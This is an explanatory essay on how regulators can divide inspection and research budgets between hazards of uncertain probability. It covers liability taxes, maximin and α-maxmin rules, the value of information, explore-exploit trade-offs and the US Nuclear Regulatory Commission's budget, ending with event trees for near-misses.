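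The tax would correct the incentive that limited liability creates. For the $100 million firm whose plant had a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $10 billion accident, a tax equal to the expected damage it couldn't pay for would be $49.5 million a year (1/200 of $9.9 billion). The firm would then buy a $1 million safeguard that removed the danger, provided the government lowered the tax once the safeguard was in place. A firm that could afford neither the safeguard nor the tax would have to close, as it should if the plant is worth less than the damage it is expected to do.

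Viscusi and Zeckhauser want to rely mainly on this system. They argue that a firm knows more about its own risks than a regulator does, that government salaries are too low to attract enough experts, and that political pressure can make regulators less vigilant. They would keep inspections but have regulators do more financial oversight and less direct control. Their evidence against regulation includes the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon oil spills and the Fukushima nuclear accident, a sample with the same bias towards failures as the disaster inquiries. BP's ability to afford a $20 billion fund also did not make it careful enough to prevent the Deepwater Horizon spill.

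Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that money cannot compensate someone for being killed, and say the emphasis should be on preventing such harms. If a court awards a victim's family only the lost income, the firm may pay far less than the $9 million at which Viscusi and Zeckhauser value preventing the death. The firm would then have too little reason to prevent the death, so regulators would still need to inspect hazards that mainly kill people.

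The tax also requires someone to estimate the probability of a disaster. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that governments can do this well, and suggest inviting insurers or other firms in the industry to bid to cover 5% of the damage above what the operator can pay. The tax for the whole excess would be twenty times the lowest bid. For the plant in the example, a fair bid would be about $2.5 million a year, and the winner would owe $495 million if the accident happened. A bidder without that much money could bid too low and go bankrupt after a disaster, which is the problem the tax was supposed to solve. Even a rich and honest bidder would have no past accidents at the plant on which to base its price.

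## How should the budget be split when the probabilities are not known?

The agency's best split, 5.6 units for R and 4.4 for C, depends on C having a rate of 1 in 200 a year. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, the whole budget should go to R, because even the tenth unit there prevents 1.5 deaths a year, while the first unit on C would prevent about 0.5. If the rate is 1 in 20, the whole budget should go to C. The agency should split the budget only if C's rate is between about 1 in 740 and 1 in 37.

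Estimates of the probability of a disaster that has never happened are commonly wrong by a factor of ten. Different methods of estimating C's annual rate from the same thirty years without a disaster give 1 in 32, 1 in 62 and 1 in 230, and the rule of three can't exclude any rate below 1 in 10.

Underestimating C's rate would lead to more avoidable deaths than overestimating it. Suppose the agency keeps to its split of 5.6 and 4.4 units. If C's true rate is 1 in 2,000, about 19.4 people die in an average year, about 8 more than the 11.8 under the best split. If the true rate is 1 in 20, the expected toll is about 340, which is 106 more than the 234 under the best split. This is a reason to shift some of the budget towards C, but how much depends on how plausible the agency finds a rate of 1 in 20.

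### Uncertainty without odds

Deep uncertainty, the lack of any well-supported probability, is an old idea in economics. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples of such uncertainty the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities in such cases.

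Sunstein treats uncertainty about probabilities as a matter of degree. An agency may know only that a probability lies between 1% and 5%, which he calls bounded uncertainty. He thinks regulators rarely face pure uncertainty, in which they can't give even a range. Hazard C is a bounded case. Suppose the agency's experts agree that its rate lies between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20 but can't agree on a narrower range.

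Many economists have denied that uncertainty without probabilities exists. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Someone who takes the New York subway to work evidently thinks a terrorist attack on it that day is very unlikely, even if she insists that nobody can know the odds. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, extends this argument to officials, who have to pick some policy, even if it is to do nothing. He also draws on the "Dutch book" argument that a bookmaker can take money from anyone whose bets break the rules of probability. For example, a person who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if a disaster happens, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, has spent £1.20 to receive £1.

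Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point about political scientists. One could get them to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

Friedman's argument applies to the agency's budget. If the agency wants to minimise deaths and puts everything into R, it is acting as if C's rate were below 1 in 740, and a critic can fairly ask the director whether she believes that. But this figure is inferred from the agency's choice and is not evidence about the hazard, so the director still needs some way to choose.

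### Rules for choosing

The table gives the total expected deaths a year from both hazards under five ways of splitting the ten units.

| Units on R / units on C | If C's rate is 1 in 2,000 | If it is 1 in 200 | If it is 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 12 | 57 | 507 |
| 5.6 / 4.4 | 19 | 49 | 340 |
| 2 / 8 | 36 | 56 | 258 |
| 1.3 / 8.7 | 41 | 60 | 248 |
| 0 / 10 | 52 | 68 | 234 |

The most familiar approach is to average the probabilities and then minimise expected loss as usual. If the agency thinks the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 54, and the best split is 1.3 units for R and 8.7 for C. But 90% of that average comes from the highest rate. If the agency gives the highest rate a 5% chance and divides the rest equally between the other two, the best split goes back to 5.6 and 4.4. Sunstein calls equal weights arbitrary, since someone who knows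 nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst case is the least bad, so it requires no weights. In the table, the worst case is always the right-hand column, so the agency would put all ten units into C. If C's true rate were 1 in 2,000, 40 more people would die each year than under the best split.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. In this example, spending on C makes the disaster less likely but never impossible, and doesn't reduce the 10,000 deaths it would cause. If the agency compares the worst possible year under each split, every split has 10,000 deaths from C plus some from R. An agency following maximin would then put the whole budget into R. Phillips-Robins makes the related complaint that no pandemic policy rules out the worst outcome, so an official can't use maximin to choose among such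 policies.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, recommended it only when the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle for regulators on these conditions. He imagines a choice between option A, which leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B, which leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would happily give up the chance of an extra $50. The agency's position is different because protecting against C means giving up the lives of people exposed to R.

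Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, prefers a weighted average of the best and worst cases, known as α-maxmin. For each option, the agency calculates

α × (loss in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (loss in the best case)

and chooses the option with the lowest total. A pessimist sets α near 1 and an optimist sets it near 0. Farber likes the method because officials have to answer only three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic should we be in balancing them? With rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20 as the two cases, an α of 0.5 gives C 9.8 units. An α of 0.25 gives it 7.5, and an α of 0.1 gives it 4.6.

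The arithmetic would be the same if α were the probability that the higher rate is correct. An agency that can't agree on that probability may find it just as hard to agree on α. Still, Farber is right that outsiders can easily see the choice of α, and politicians may be better placed than engineers to decide how cautious a country should be.

*Break-even analysis* finds how likely C must be for the spending to be worthwhile. Suppose the agency now spends everything on R and is considering moving four units to C. The move would allow about 8.3 more deaths a year from R and cut C's rate by 33%, so it would save lives overall if C's rate is above about 1 in 400. The experts may never agree on C's rate, but they might well agree on whether it is above 1 in 400.

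Sometimes the range makes the decision easy. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead, whatever the probabilities within that range. C is harder because its range, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, includes values above and below 1 in 400. An analyst can then at least identify the single disputed number on which the proposal depends.

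Farber also describes robust decision making, a technique from the research organisation RAND. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and run it again. They want a plan that does fairly well across the range, even if it is never the best one. A simple version of this test calculates how many more lives each split could lose than the best split for the true rate. Spending 2 units on R and 8 on C loses at most about 24 more lives a year at any rate between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20. The original split could lose 106 more, and putting everything into C could lose 40 more. The 2 and 8 split is probably the most attractive choice if the agency can't say anything about the probabilities within the range. But this result depends heavily on the ends of the range, so whoever persuades the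 agency that 1 in 20 is plausible will largely decide the budget.

### A precautionary principle for catastrophes

The precautionary principle, in its usual forms, tells governments to act against serious threats before anybody has proved how likely they are. Although Sunstein is one of its best-known critics, he defended a narrower version for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). His reasons were that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that uncertainty differs from measurable risk.

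Farber explains that Sunstein offered several versions of increasing strictness. Under the mildest, regulators need only consider even very unlikely catastrophes. Under a stronger one, they pay for a margin of safety, as a household pays for insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its price. Under the strictest, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

The insurance version works well for C. Giving C 6 units instead of 4.4 loses about 1.4 lives a year if the rate is 1 in 200 and about 6 if it is 1 in 2,000, but saves about 43 if it is 1 in 20. A cautious agency could reasonably accept the smaller losses to guard against the larger one.

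Sunstein has since suggested that the strictest version is most reasonable when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains from the two do not differ hugely, and avoiding the worst case does not itself cause extremely large losses. Putting the whole budget into C meets the last condition poorly, because it loses about 20 more lives a year than the original split if C's rate is 1 in 200, and about 32 more if it is 1 in 2,000. The conditions suit a cheap precaution against a terrible accident much better than they suit a choice between two groups of potential victims.

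### When the worst cases swamp the sum

Suppose C also has larger versions, and an accident with ten times as many deaths is ten times rarer: 10,000 deaths at 1 in 200 a year, 100,000 at 1 in 2,000, a million at 1 in 20,000. Each version adds 50 expected deaths a year, so the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst adds larger accidents. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes the accident only five times rarer, the versions add 50, 100, 200, 400 and so on. The total then depends mostly on the largest accidents, which the agency knows least about.

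A distribution has heavy (or fat) tails if extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would imply. Phillips-Robins gives the example of American share prices, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. On a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed how heavy tails can affect a cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Scientists have estimated a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. We don't know whether the uncertainty follows a bell curve, which would leave little chance of warming much above six degrees, or has a heavy tail, which would leave a greater than 1% chance of warming above ten.

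Weitzman combined heavy tails with the standard economic assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. In the usual formulas, the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is heavy enough, the expected loss is infinite, and the analysis implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger. He called this the *dismal theorem*.

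The main reply is that losses do have a limit. No disaster can be worse than human extinction, and people don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of dying for other things. Once the analyst sets a limit, the expected loss is finite. Phillips-Robins accepts this but points out that the expected loss then depends heavily on the limit chosen. In the example where larger accidents are only five times rarer, a limit of 100 million deaths gives an expected loss of 1,550 deaths a year, and a limit of a billion gives 3,150.

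He concludes that officials should still do the calculation, but treat the result as an indication of which way to go. That seems right. If the expected loss is infinite under every option, the theorem can't help the agency rank them, and someone still has to find out which precautions would make the worst accidents less likely.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger, which could harm millions of people. A regulator who follows maximin must reject the drug. In other cases, either choice could lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens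 might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, and artificial intelligence might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

This objection is strong against a rule that forbids creating any risk, but much weaker against the insurance version. The agency can compare how bad the worst cases are with what it would give up to avoid them, even if it can't put exact odds on either. Sunstein himself accepts in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

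Gardiner proposes considering only credible threats. Phillips-Robins replies that an agency can't decide what is credible without using probabilities, and would need different thresholds for different dangers. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% chance of a laboratory leak is not. He is right that the threshold needs a probability, but a rough one can be enough. Someone may be confident that C's rate is above 1 in 10,000 without knowing whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500.

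Maximin is harder to apply when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society with many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, all of them expensive to prevent. If it applies maximin to even one of them, it may have no money left for other serious harms, including some that have a 90% chance of happening. An agency with twenty hazards like C would face the same problem and would need some other way to rank them.

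### Tiny chances of enormous harms

An agency that relies on expected loss has a different problem, because a tiny probability of a large enough harm can outweigh everything else. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that value, a $10 million project pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 60 million. Almost anyone can claim that a project lowers the risk by that much, and nobody can check the claim. In the extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's Mugging, suggesting that something could end humanity would be enough to justify stopping it or spending the whole budget on the threat.

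The best reply is that an agency shouldn't take such estimates at face value. It has some experience of what projects usually achieve, and the less reliable a new estimate is, the more weight that experience should get. Suppose past projects typically changed the number of deaths by about 10 in either direction, and averaged zero. An advocate now claims that a new project will save v lives, and the claim is so speculative that its typical error is as large as v itself. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate as

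v × 10² / (10² + v²)

A claim of 10 lives is then worth 5, a claim of 100 about 1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.1, so past a certain point a bigger claim lowers the project's estimated value.

This approach deals well with wild claims, but it could lead an agency to dismiss a real danger. The bell curve implies that projects with enormous benefits almost never exist, which may be false for heavy-tailed harms. If agencies have seldom tried to prevent catastrophes, their past projects are also a poor guide to what prevention could achieve.

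Refusing to consider small probabilities at all is also hard to justify. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to saving one person for certain. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. Repeating that trade often enough would leave them with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. Anyone who rejects the last offer has to say which of the earlier steps was the mistake. Phillips-Robins doesn't solve this problem, but he advises that when a calculation depends on a very low probability of a vast harm, officials should also be able to make a plausible case for the policy in words.

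Hazard C is far more likely than that. Even a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year is about a 1.5% chance over a thirty-year career, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks.

### What American agencies are told to do

The main American guidance on analysing the costs and benefits of new regulations is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to federal agencies. Under the 2003 version, agencies can present several plausible scenarios without estimating how likely each one is when scientific uncertainty is too large. They should also consider more research before making a rule if the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion. Farber complains that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency that followed it for R and C could publish only the three columns of the table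 above.

The revised Circular A-4 (OMB, 2023) replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the revision set a default rate of 2% a year for discounting future effects and recommended that agencies count effects around the world. Both changes matter for catastrophes, which may harm people who aren't born yet and often cross borders. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

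In an executive order at the end of January 2025, President Trump told OMB to revoke the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies are therefore back to guidance that was already old when Farber criticised it. Cordes, who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks an update is justified, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

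The same order told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total added cost of that year's new rules well below zero. This makes precautions against rare disasters harder to adopt even if they pass a cost-benefit test, because the cap is based only on the cost of rules, not on the harm they prevent.

Uncertainty can also lead regulators to leave a benefit out of the calculation. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports. The agency said the old figures implied more certainty than was justified, and that it would still report the reductions in emissions while it looked for other methods. It could have acknowledged the uncertainty by giving a break-even figure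 instead of leaving the benefit blank.

### Proposals to review catastrophic risks

In 2022 the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, published the essays by Farber and Phillips-Robins, along with one by the legal scholar Michael Livermore. Farber wanted the circular to point agencies to methods such as α-maxmin and robust decision making, and to have them explain which one they used and why. Phillips-Robins wanted it to require numerical estimates for catastrophic risks, backed by an argument in words. He also proposed that each relevant agency send the White House a yearly plan with experts' estimates of the probability and size of the dangers in its field, the uncertainty in those estimates, and proposals for reducing the risks. In a set of non-binding principles, he advised agencies not to ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. However,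 he called a threat catastrophic only if it could kill at least tens of millions of people, so hazard C would not qualify.

Better methods would currently make little difference to R and C, because Circular A-4 covers formal rules. An agency doesn't have to produce a cost-benefit analysis when it moves inspectors from one hazard to another, or when it leaves them where they are. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, thinks this is the main problem. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the rules that agencies propose, so it can restrain an overactive agency, but it hardly ever examines a decision to do nothing. He argues that doing nothing is usually the more dangerous mistake for catastrophic risks.

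He proposed that the president order a government-wide review, led by OIRA, to look for precautions whose benefits exceed their costs. It would invite public comments, work through the backlog of neglected risks, and then continue as a regular process. It could recommend research or new laws as well as regulations. OIRA had done similar work on a smaller scale. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public letters urging them to act. In one, it pressed for labels showing the trans-fat content of food. Under Barack Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars.

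Livermore admits that neither effort produced overwhelming results, and that both may have taken agencies away from more valuable work. A review of catastrophic risks could do the same. OIRA was already severely short of staff, so he wanted Congress to pay for the extra work.

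## When is research worth more than inspection?

An agency that doesn't know C's rate can choose a split that does fairly well across the range of possible rates, or spend part of its budget on research to narrow that range. Engineers could test relief valves, model how a gas cloud would spread, or study why similar plants have failed. But the same money could pay for inspections, so the lives those inspections would have saved count against the research.

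### Reducing a risk and reducing uncertainty about it

Paoli and Wiles (2015), in *Key Analytical Capabilities of a Best-in-Class Regulator*, argue that regulators need to distinguish the goal of reducing risks from the goal of reducing uncertainty about how large those risks are. Suppose a government has banned a chemical from consumer goods, and an agency now samples goods in shops to confirm that manufacturers have stopped using it. The ban had already reduced the risk to almost nothing, but the agency could only assert this before it took samples. The sampling makes it what Paoli and Wiles call "a risk that is known to be low". Some work serves both goals. Inspectors who test imported goods, for example, learn how common a contaminant is and keep contaminated shipments out of shops.

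Paoli and Wiles give fairly general advice on dividing resources. Reducing risk is usually the main goal, but regulators will probably always have to gather some information too. For instance, an agency that moves most of its staff away from an activity may want to keep a little surveillance there to check that the move was right. Paoli and Wiles also warn that public pressure to study a risk that is probably low can take money from risks the agency already knows are higher. The agency may give in too easily, because evidence that a risk is low protects its reputation.

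They don't offer a way to calculate how much a particular piece of information is worth, but decision theory does.

### What a study is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose an agency is considering a precaution that would halve the risk of a disaster but occupy inspectors whose routine work saves 20 lives a year. The agency thinks there is a 25% chance that the disaster risk is high, at 100 expected deaths a year, and a 75% chance that it is low, at 10.

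| | Risk is high (25% likely) | Risk is low (75% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved a year by the precaution | 50 | 5 | 16.25 |
| Lives saved a year by routine inspections | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without a study, the agency should reject the precaution, because 16.25 is less than 20. If it could find out for certain whether the risk was high, it would adopt the precaution only in that case and save, on average,

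0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 = 27.5 lives a year

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 7.5 lives a year, which is the most that any study of this risk could be worth.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose engineers can do one that gives a warning 80% of the time if the risk is high, and a false alarm 10% of the time if it is low. The chance that the risk is high and the study gives a warning is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In that case the agency saves 30 more lives a year than it would have (50 instead of 20). The chance of a false alarm is 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%, and a false alarm costs 15 lives a year (5 instead of 20). The study is worth

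0.2 × 30 − 0.075 × 15 ≈ 4.9 lives a year

If the research takes up staff who would otherwise have saved 5 lives, it saves that many in about a year once the engineers have finished.

The same method gives a rough value for research on hazard C. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate is 1 in 20, and that 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely otherwise, so it keeps its original split of effort. Learning the true rate would save about 9 more lives a year on average, mostly because of the small chance that the rate is 1 in 20. With one fewer of the ten units for a year, inspections would save a little over 3 fewer lives. No study could reveal C's rate exactly, but one that delivered half the gain from knowing it would still be a better use of that unit than more inspections.

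### When the value falls to zero

These figures assume that the agency will decide differently after a warning. The precaution saves more lives than routine work only if the chance that the risk is high exceeds one in three. After a warning from the engineers' study, that chance rises from 25% to 73%, so the agency adopts the precaution. Suppose a cheaper study detects a high risk only half the time and gives false alarms 40% of the time. A warning then raises the chance from 25% to only 29%. The agency should reject the precaution whatever the result, so the cheaper study is worth nothing, even though it provides some evidence.

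Information tends to be worth most when the choice is close, and even a good study is worthless to an agency that is already confident enough. The better study could change the decision only if the agency's starting probability for the high risk was between about 6% and 69%. The agency's 25% estimate could therefore be quite wrong without making the study pointless. The study also couldn't change the decision if the inspectors' routine work saved 60 lives a year, because the agency would keep them on it even if it knew the disaster risk was high. The same is true if their work saved only 3, because the agency would then adopt the precaution even if it knew the risk was low.

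Sampling goods for a banned chemical can pass this test. If the agency would order a recall when it found the chemical, the value of sampling is the chance of finding it multiplied by the harm a recall would prevent. If the agency would do nothing, the sampling has no value as information, though it may still reassure the public.

A study also has to finish early enough for the agency to use the result. Suppose the better study takes three years and uses staff who would otherwise save 5 lives a year, or 15 in total. If the hazardous plant will run for another ten years, the agency can use the result for seven of them and save about 34 lives. If the plant will close in six years, the result saves slightly fewer than 15 lives, and the agency should keep the staff on inspections. If it will close in three, the study will finish too late to save any lives.

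Finally, the agency must be able to act on what it learns. Unless it helped to change the rules, further research would have been worth very little to the American officials who had no power to act on the risks of offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. If the agency in the example has only an even chance of being able to adopt the precaution after a warning, the study's value falls from 4.9 lives a year to 2.4, and if the law forbids the precaution, the study's value falls to zero.

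Sometimes the obstacle is simply that officials can't see data their agency already has. Paoli and Wiles paraphrase a complaint from regulatory officials that their new computer systems made it easy to book travel to an inspection but didn't show the results of the last one. An agency like that should probably fix its database before it pays for new research.

### Why agencies keep inspecting the same places

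In the cases so far, the agency knew which risk to study. But an agency may also be ignoring a risk because its own records make that risk look small.

Suppose an agency makes 200 visits a year to bakeries and battery warehouses. One bakery in 10 has a serious fault, and so does one warehouse in 5, but the agency doesn't know either figure. In a trial it visits five warehouses and finds no serious faults, which has about a 33% chance of happening. It then sends all its inspectors to bakeries, where they find about 20 serious faults a year. The results seem to justify the decision, and the agency doesn't discover its mistake because it never goes back to the warehouses.

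If the trial had made the warehouses look worse than they were, the agency would have sent more inspectors, who would soon have found the true rate. So an agency that assigns inspectors based on past results tends to correct its overestimates of risk but keep its underestimates.

Statisticians call this a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Exploiting means using the option that has worked best so far, and exploring means trying a less familiar one to learn about it. Someone who always orders the same dish at a restaurant is sure of a decent dinner but never finds out whether another dish is better. The agency could explore by reserving 20 of its 200 visits for randomly chosen warehouses. The chance of finding no faults in 20 visits would be about 1%. If the warehouses had no faults, the agency would miss about two bakery faults a year by spending those visits on warehouses.

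The agency would do better to guarantee each type of site a few exploratory visits than to choose sites at random. If it picked 20 sites a year at random, and only a tenth of all sites were warehouses, it would visit about two warehouses and most likely find nothing wrong. Exploring is worth more when the agency can use what it learns for longer, so a new technology that may spread for decades deserves more exploration than a process that is about to disappear. A director who will soon leave has less reason to explore, since a successor gets most of the benefit.

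Random visits only partly make up for the lack of evidence about rare disasters. A disaster is unlikely to happen during the visit, so the inspector has to recognise a condition that could lead to one, such as a disabled alarm. She won't recognise a danger that nobody has thought of, and if she uses the usual checklist, she will just ask the old questions at a new site.

Agencies therefore also need to look for unfamiliar risks in other ways. Warner, the adviser to New Zealand's maritime regulator, recommends that a regulator first work out what kind of problem it faces. Where several changes interact unpredictably, he suggests earlier contact with innovators and *horizon scanning*, the systematic search for early evidence of new technologies and dangers. Most of what such a search finds will turn out not to matter, and an agency can't easily tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough.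 It could waste less effort by asking what inspectors would do differently if a suspected danger were real, and dropping the suspicion if nobody can answer.

### How the US nuclear regulator divides its money

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants and has its own research office. The table combines the figures for operating and new reactors from the NRC's latest budget request, the *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, published in April 2026. Oversight includes inspection, and licensing covers reviews of applications from companies.

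| Work on reactors | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | $140.0 million | $131.4 million | −6% |
| Licensing | $122.7 million | $124.7 million | +2% |
| Research | $61.7 million | $50.7 million | −18% |

Research would receive about 11% of the $461 million requested for reactor safety, down from 12%, and the NRC would spend about $2.60 on oversight for every dollar it spends on research.

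The NRC describes its research as "confirmatory and anticipatory". Confirmatory research checks the technical basis for a safety decision, and anticipatory research prepares the agency for problems and technologies it expects to face. For operating reactors, the topics include fire safety, earthquakes, ageing materials and human error. The NRC justifies the cut to this research as a way to concentrate on high-priority work. For new reactors, it says that its commissioners wanted a narrower research programme and that it needs to move money from preparation to licensing because it expects more applications. The affected projects include computer modelling, cyber security and very small reactors.

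Moving money from research to licensing makes sense if the research has already answered the questions that reviewers will ask. Otherwise, it may cut research at the wrong time. The NRC has aligned its reviews of applications from operating reactors with 12- and 18-month periods. A three-year study can't inform an 18-month review unless it starts at least 18 months before the application arrives. Faster licensing therefore makes early research more valuable, if the agency can predict which applications are coming.

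The NRC spends a small share of its research money on work with no immediate use. Its *Research Prospectus for Fiscal Years 2022 through 2024* describes the Future Focused Research programme, which prepares the agency for new technologies and usually completes projects within three years. The programme awarded $1.8 million for outside work in its first three years, while the research office had a budget of over $80 million in 2022 alone. This comparison understates the NRC's exploratory research, because it leaves out staff time and because the office's other projects also prepare for future needs. The NRC also gave universities $7.3 million in 2020 for 15 research projects, chosen from over 160 proposals. The 2026 budget included $12.4 million for the university programme, but the 2027 request includes no money for it.

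The NRC usually justifies research by showing which regulatory work needs it. Callan (1997), in *Methodology and Criteria for Evaluating Core Research Capabilities*, asked the commissioners to approve a method for deciding what expertise the research office needed, which of the agency's functions each kind of expertise would support, and how many people and how much money each would require. This method connects research to decisions, as the value of information requires, but it tends to favour questions that people in the agency are already asking. When the NRC began a long-term research plan for its 2009 budget, its routine planning covered only needs for the present and the next few years, so staff had to list later problems separately.

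### Whether to repeat somebody else's tests

In 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies applying for reactor licences reuse test data from projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. At a Senate hearing in May, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency would not repeat fuel tests that the Department of Energy had already done, but would check whether the data met its requirements, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

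The worked case partly supports him. Suppose the agency repeats the engineers' study with the same accuracy and independent errors. If the original study gave a warning and the repeat does not, the chance that the risk is high is still 37%, above one in three, so the agency should adopt the precaution anyway. Repeating the study after a warning is therefore worth nothing. Repeating it after a reassuring result can change the decision, but a plan to do so adds less than 0.2 lives a year to the original 4.9.

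This depends on trusting the original study. If its sponsor would have reported a low risk whatever the engineers found, the original is worth nothing and the repeat is worth the full 4.9 lives a year. Critics of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, also worried about independence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents argued classified data could prevent proper civilian oversight, and that the two departments accept different levels of risk than commercial regulators do. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed.

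An independent review requires people who can spot a bad test. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told the senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and had hired 59. The NRC might save money by not repeating tests, but it needs to spend some of the savings on people with the expertise to review them.

### Research as an excuse for delay

A firm that faces an expensive rule has a reason to ask for another study, and so does an official who would rather not decide. Both can use Circular A-4's advice to consider more research in uncertain cases to justify the request.

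Whether waiting does any harm depends on what the agency would do without the study. In the worked case, it would reject the precaution, so waiting for the result loses no lives beyond those the study's staff could have saved. But if the agency thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is high, it would expect the precaution to save 27.5 lives a year, compared with 20 from routine work. Waiting three years for the engineers' study would then lose 7.5 lives a year, or 22.5 in total. The better decision afterwards would save only 3.75 more lives a year, so it would take another six years to make up the loss.

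The agency should usually adopt the precaution at once and do the study in the meantime. If the result is reassuring, the agency can send the inspectors back to their routine work.

This works only if the agency can reverse the precaution. If the precaution would be permanent and the plant will run for thirty years, waiting for the study would save about 79 more lives than adopting the precaution immediately. Some delay is therefore justified before an agency does something irreversible. Precautions that seem easy to reverse can also be hard to reverse in practice. Paoli and Wiles observe that regulators find it difficult to prove, and to admit publicly, that an activity achieves little, and that unions and campaign groups may resist when an agency tries to stop one.

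An agency can make research harder to abuse by publishing, before a study starts, which results would lead it to adopt the precaution and when it will decide, whatever evidence it has by then. It can also ask a firm that wants more research what result would persuade it to accept the rule. If the firm can't name one, it is asking for a delay. If a good study has already found evidence of a risk, the agency can refuse to repeat the study unless the firm identifies a specific flaw.

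## How can near-misses be used to estimate the risk of a disaster?

An agency can sometimes learn more about hazard C without paying for a study, because every safeguard failure at a plant provides evidence. In the version of C with 100 gas tanks, the pressure in one of the tanks surges about every two years. About every twenty years, the operators fail to stop a surge, and only the relief valve can prevent a release. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore probably include about 15 surges and one or two narrow escapes.

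An agency that counts surges can also notice a change sooner. To detect a 20% fall in surges, it would need about 400 years of records on each side of the change, compared with 40,000 for disasters. Even 400 years is far too long, so the agency should also count more common failures, such as alarms that don't work when tested.

### From a fault to an accident

Analysts set out such a path in an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with a fault and splits at each safeguard into two branches, one where it works and one where it fails. They multiply the probabilities along a path to find the probability of its outcome.

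Suppose a made-up type of reactor loses its normal cooling once in 10 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. An accident requires all three failures, so its rate is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 reactor-years

A country with 100 of these reactors accumulates 1,000 reactor-years in a decade.

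| Event | Expected number in 1,000 reactor-years | Chance that each becomes an accident | Number × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling fails | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| First backup also fails | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Second backup also fails (an accident) | 0.01 | Certain | 0.01 |

The third column gives the *conditional accident probability*, the chance that an event becomes an accident, given what has already failed.

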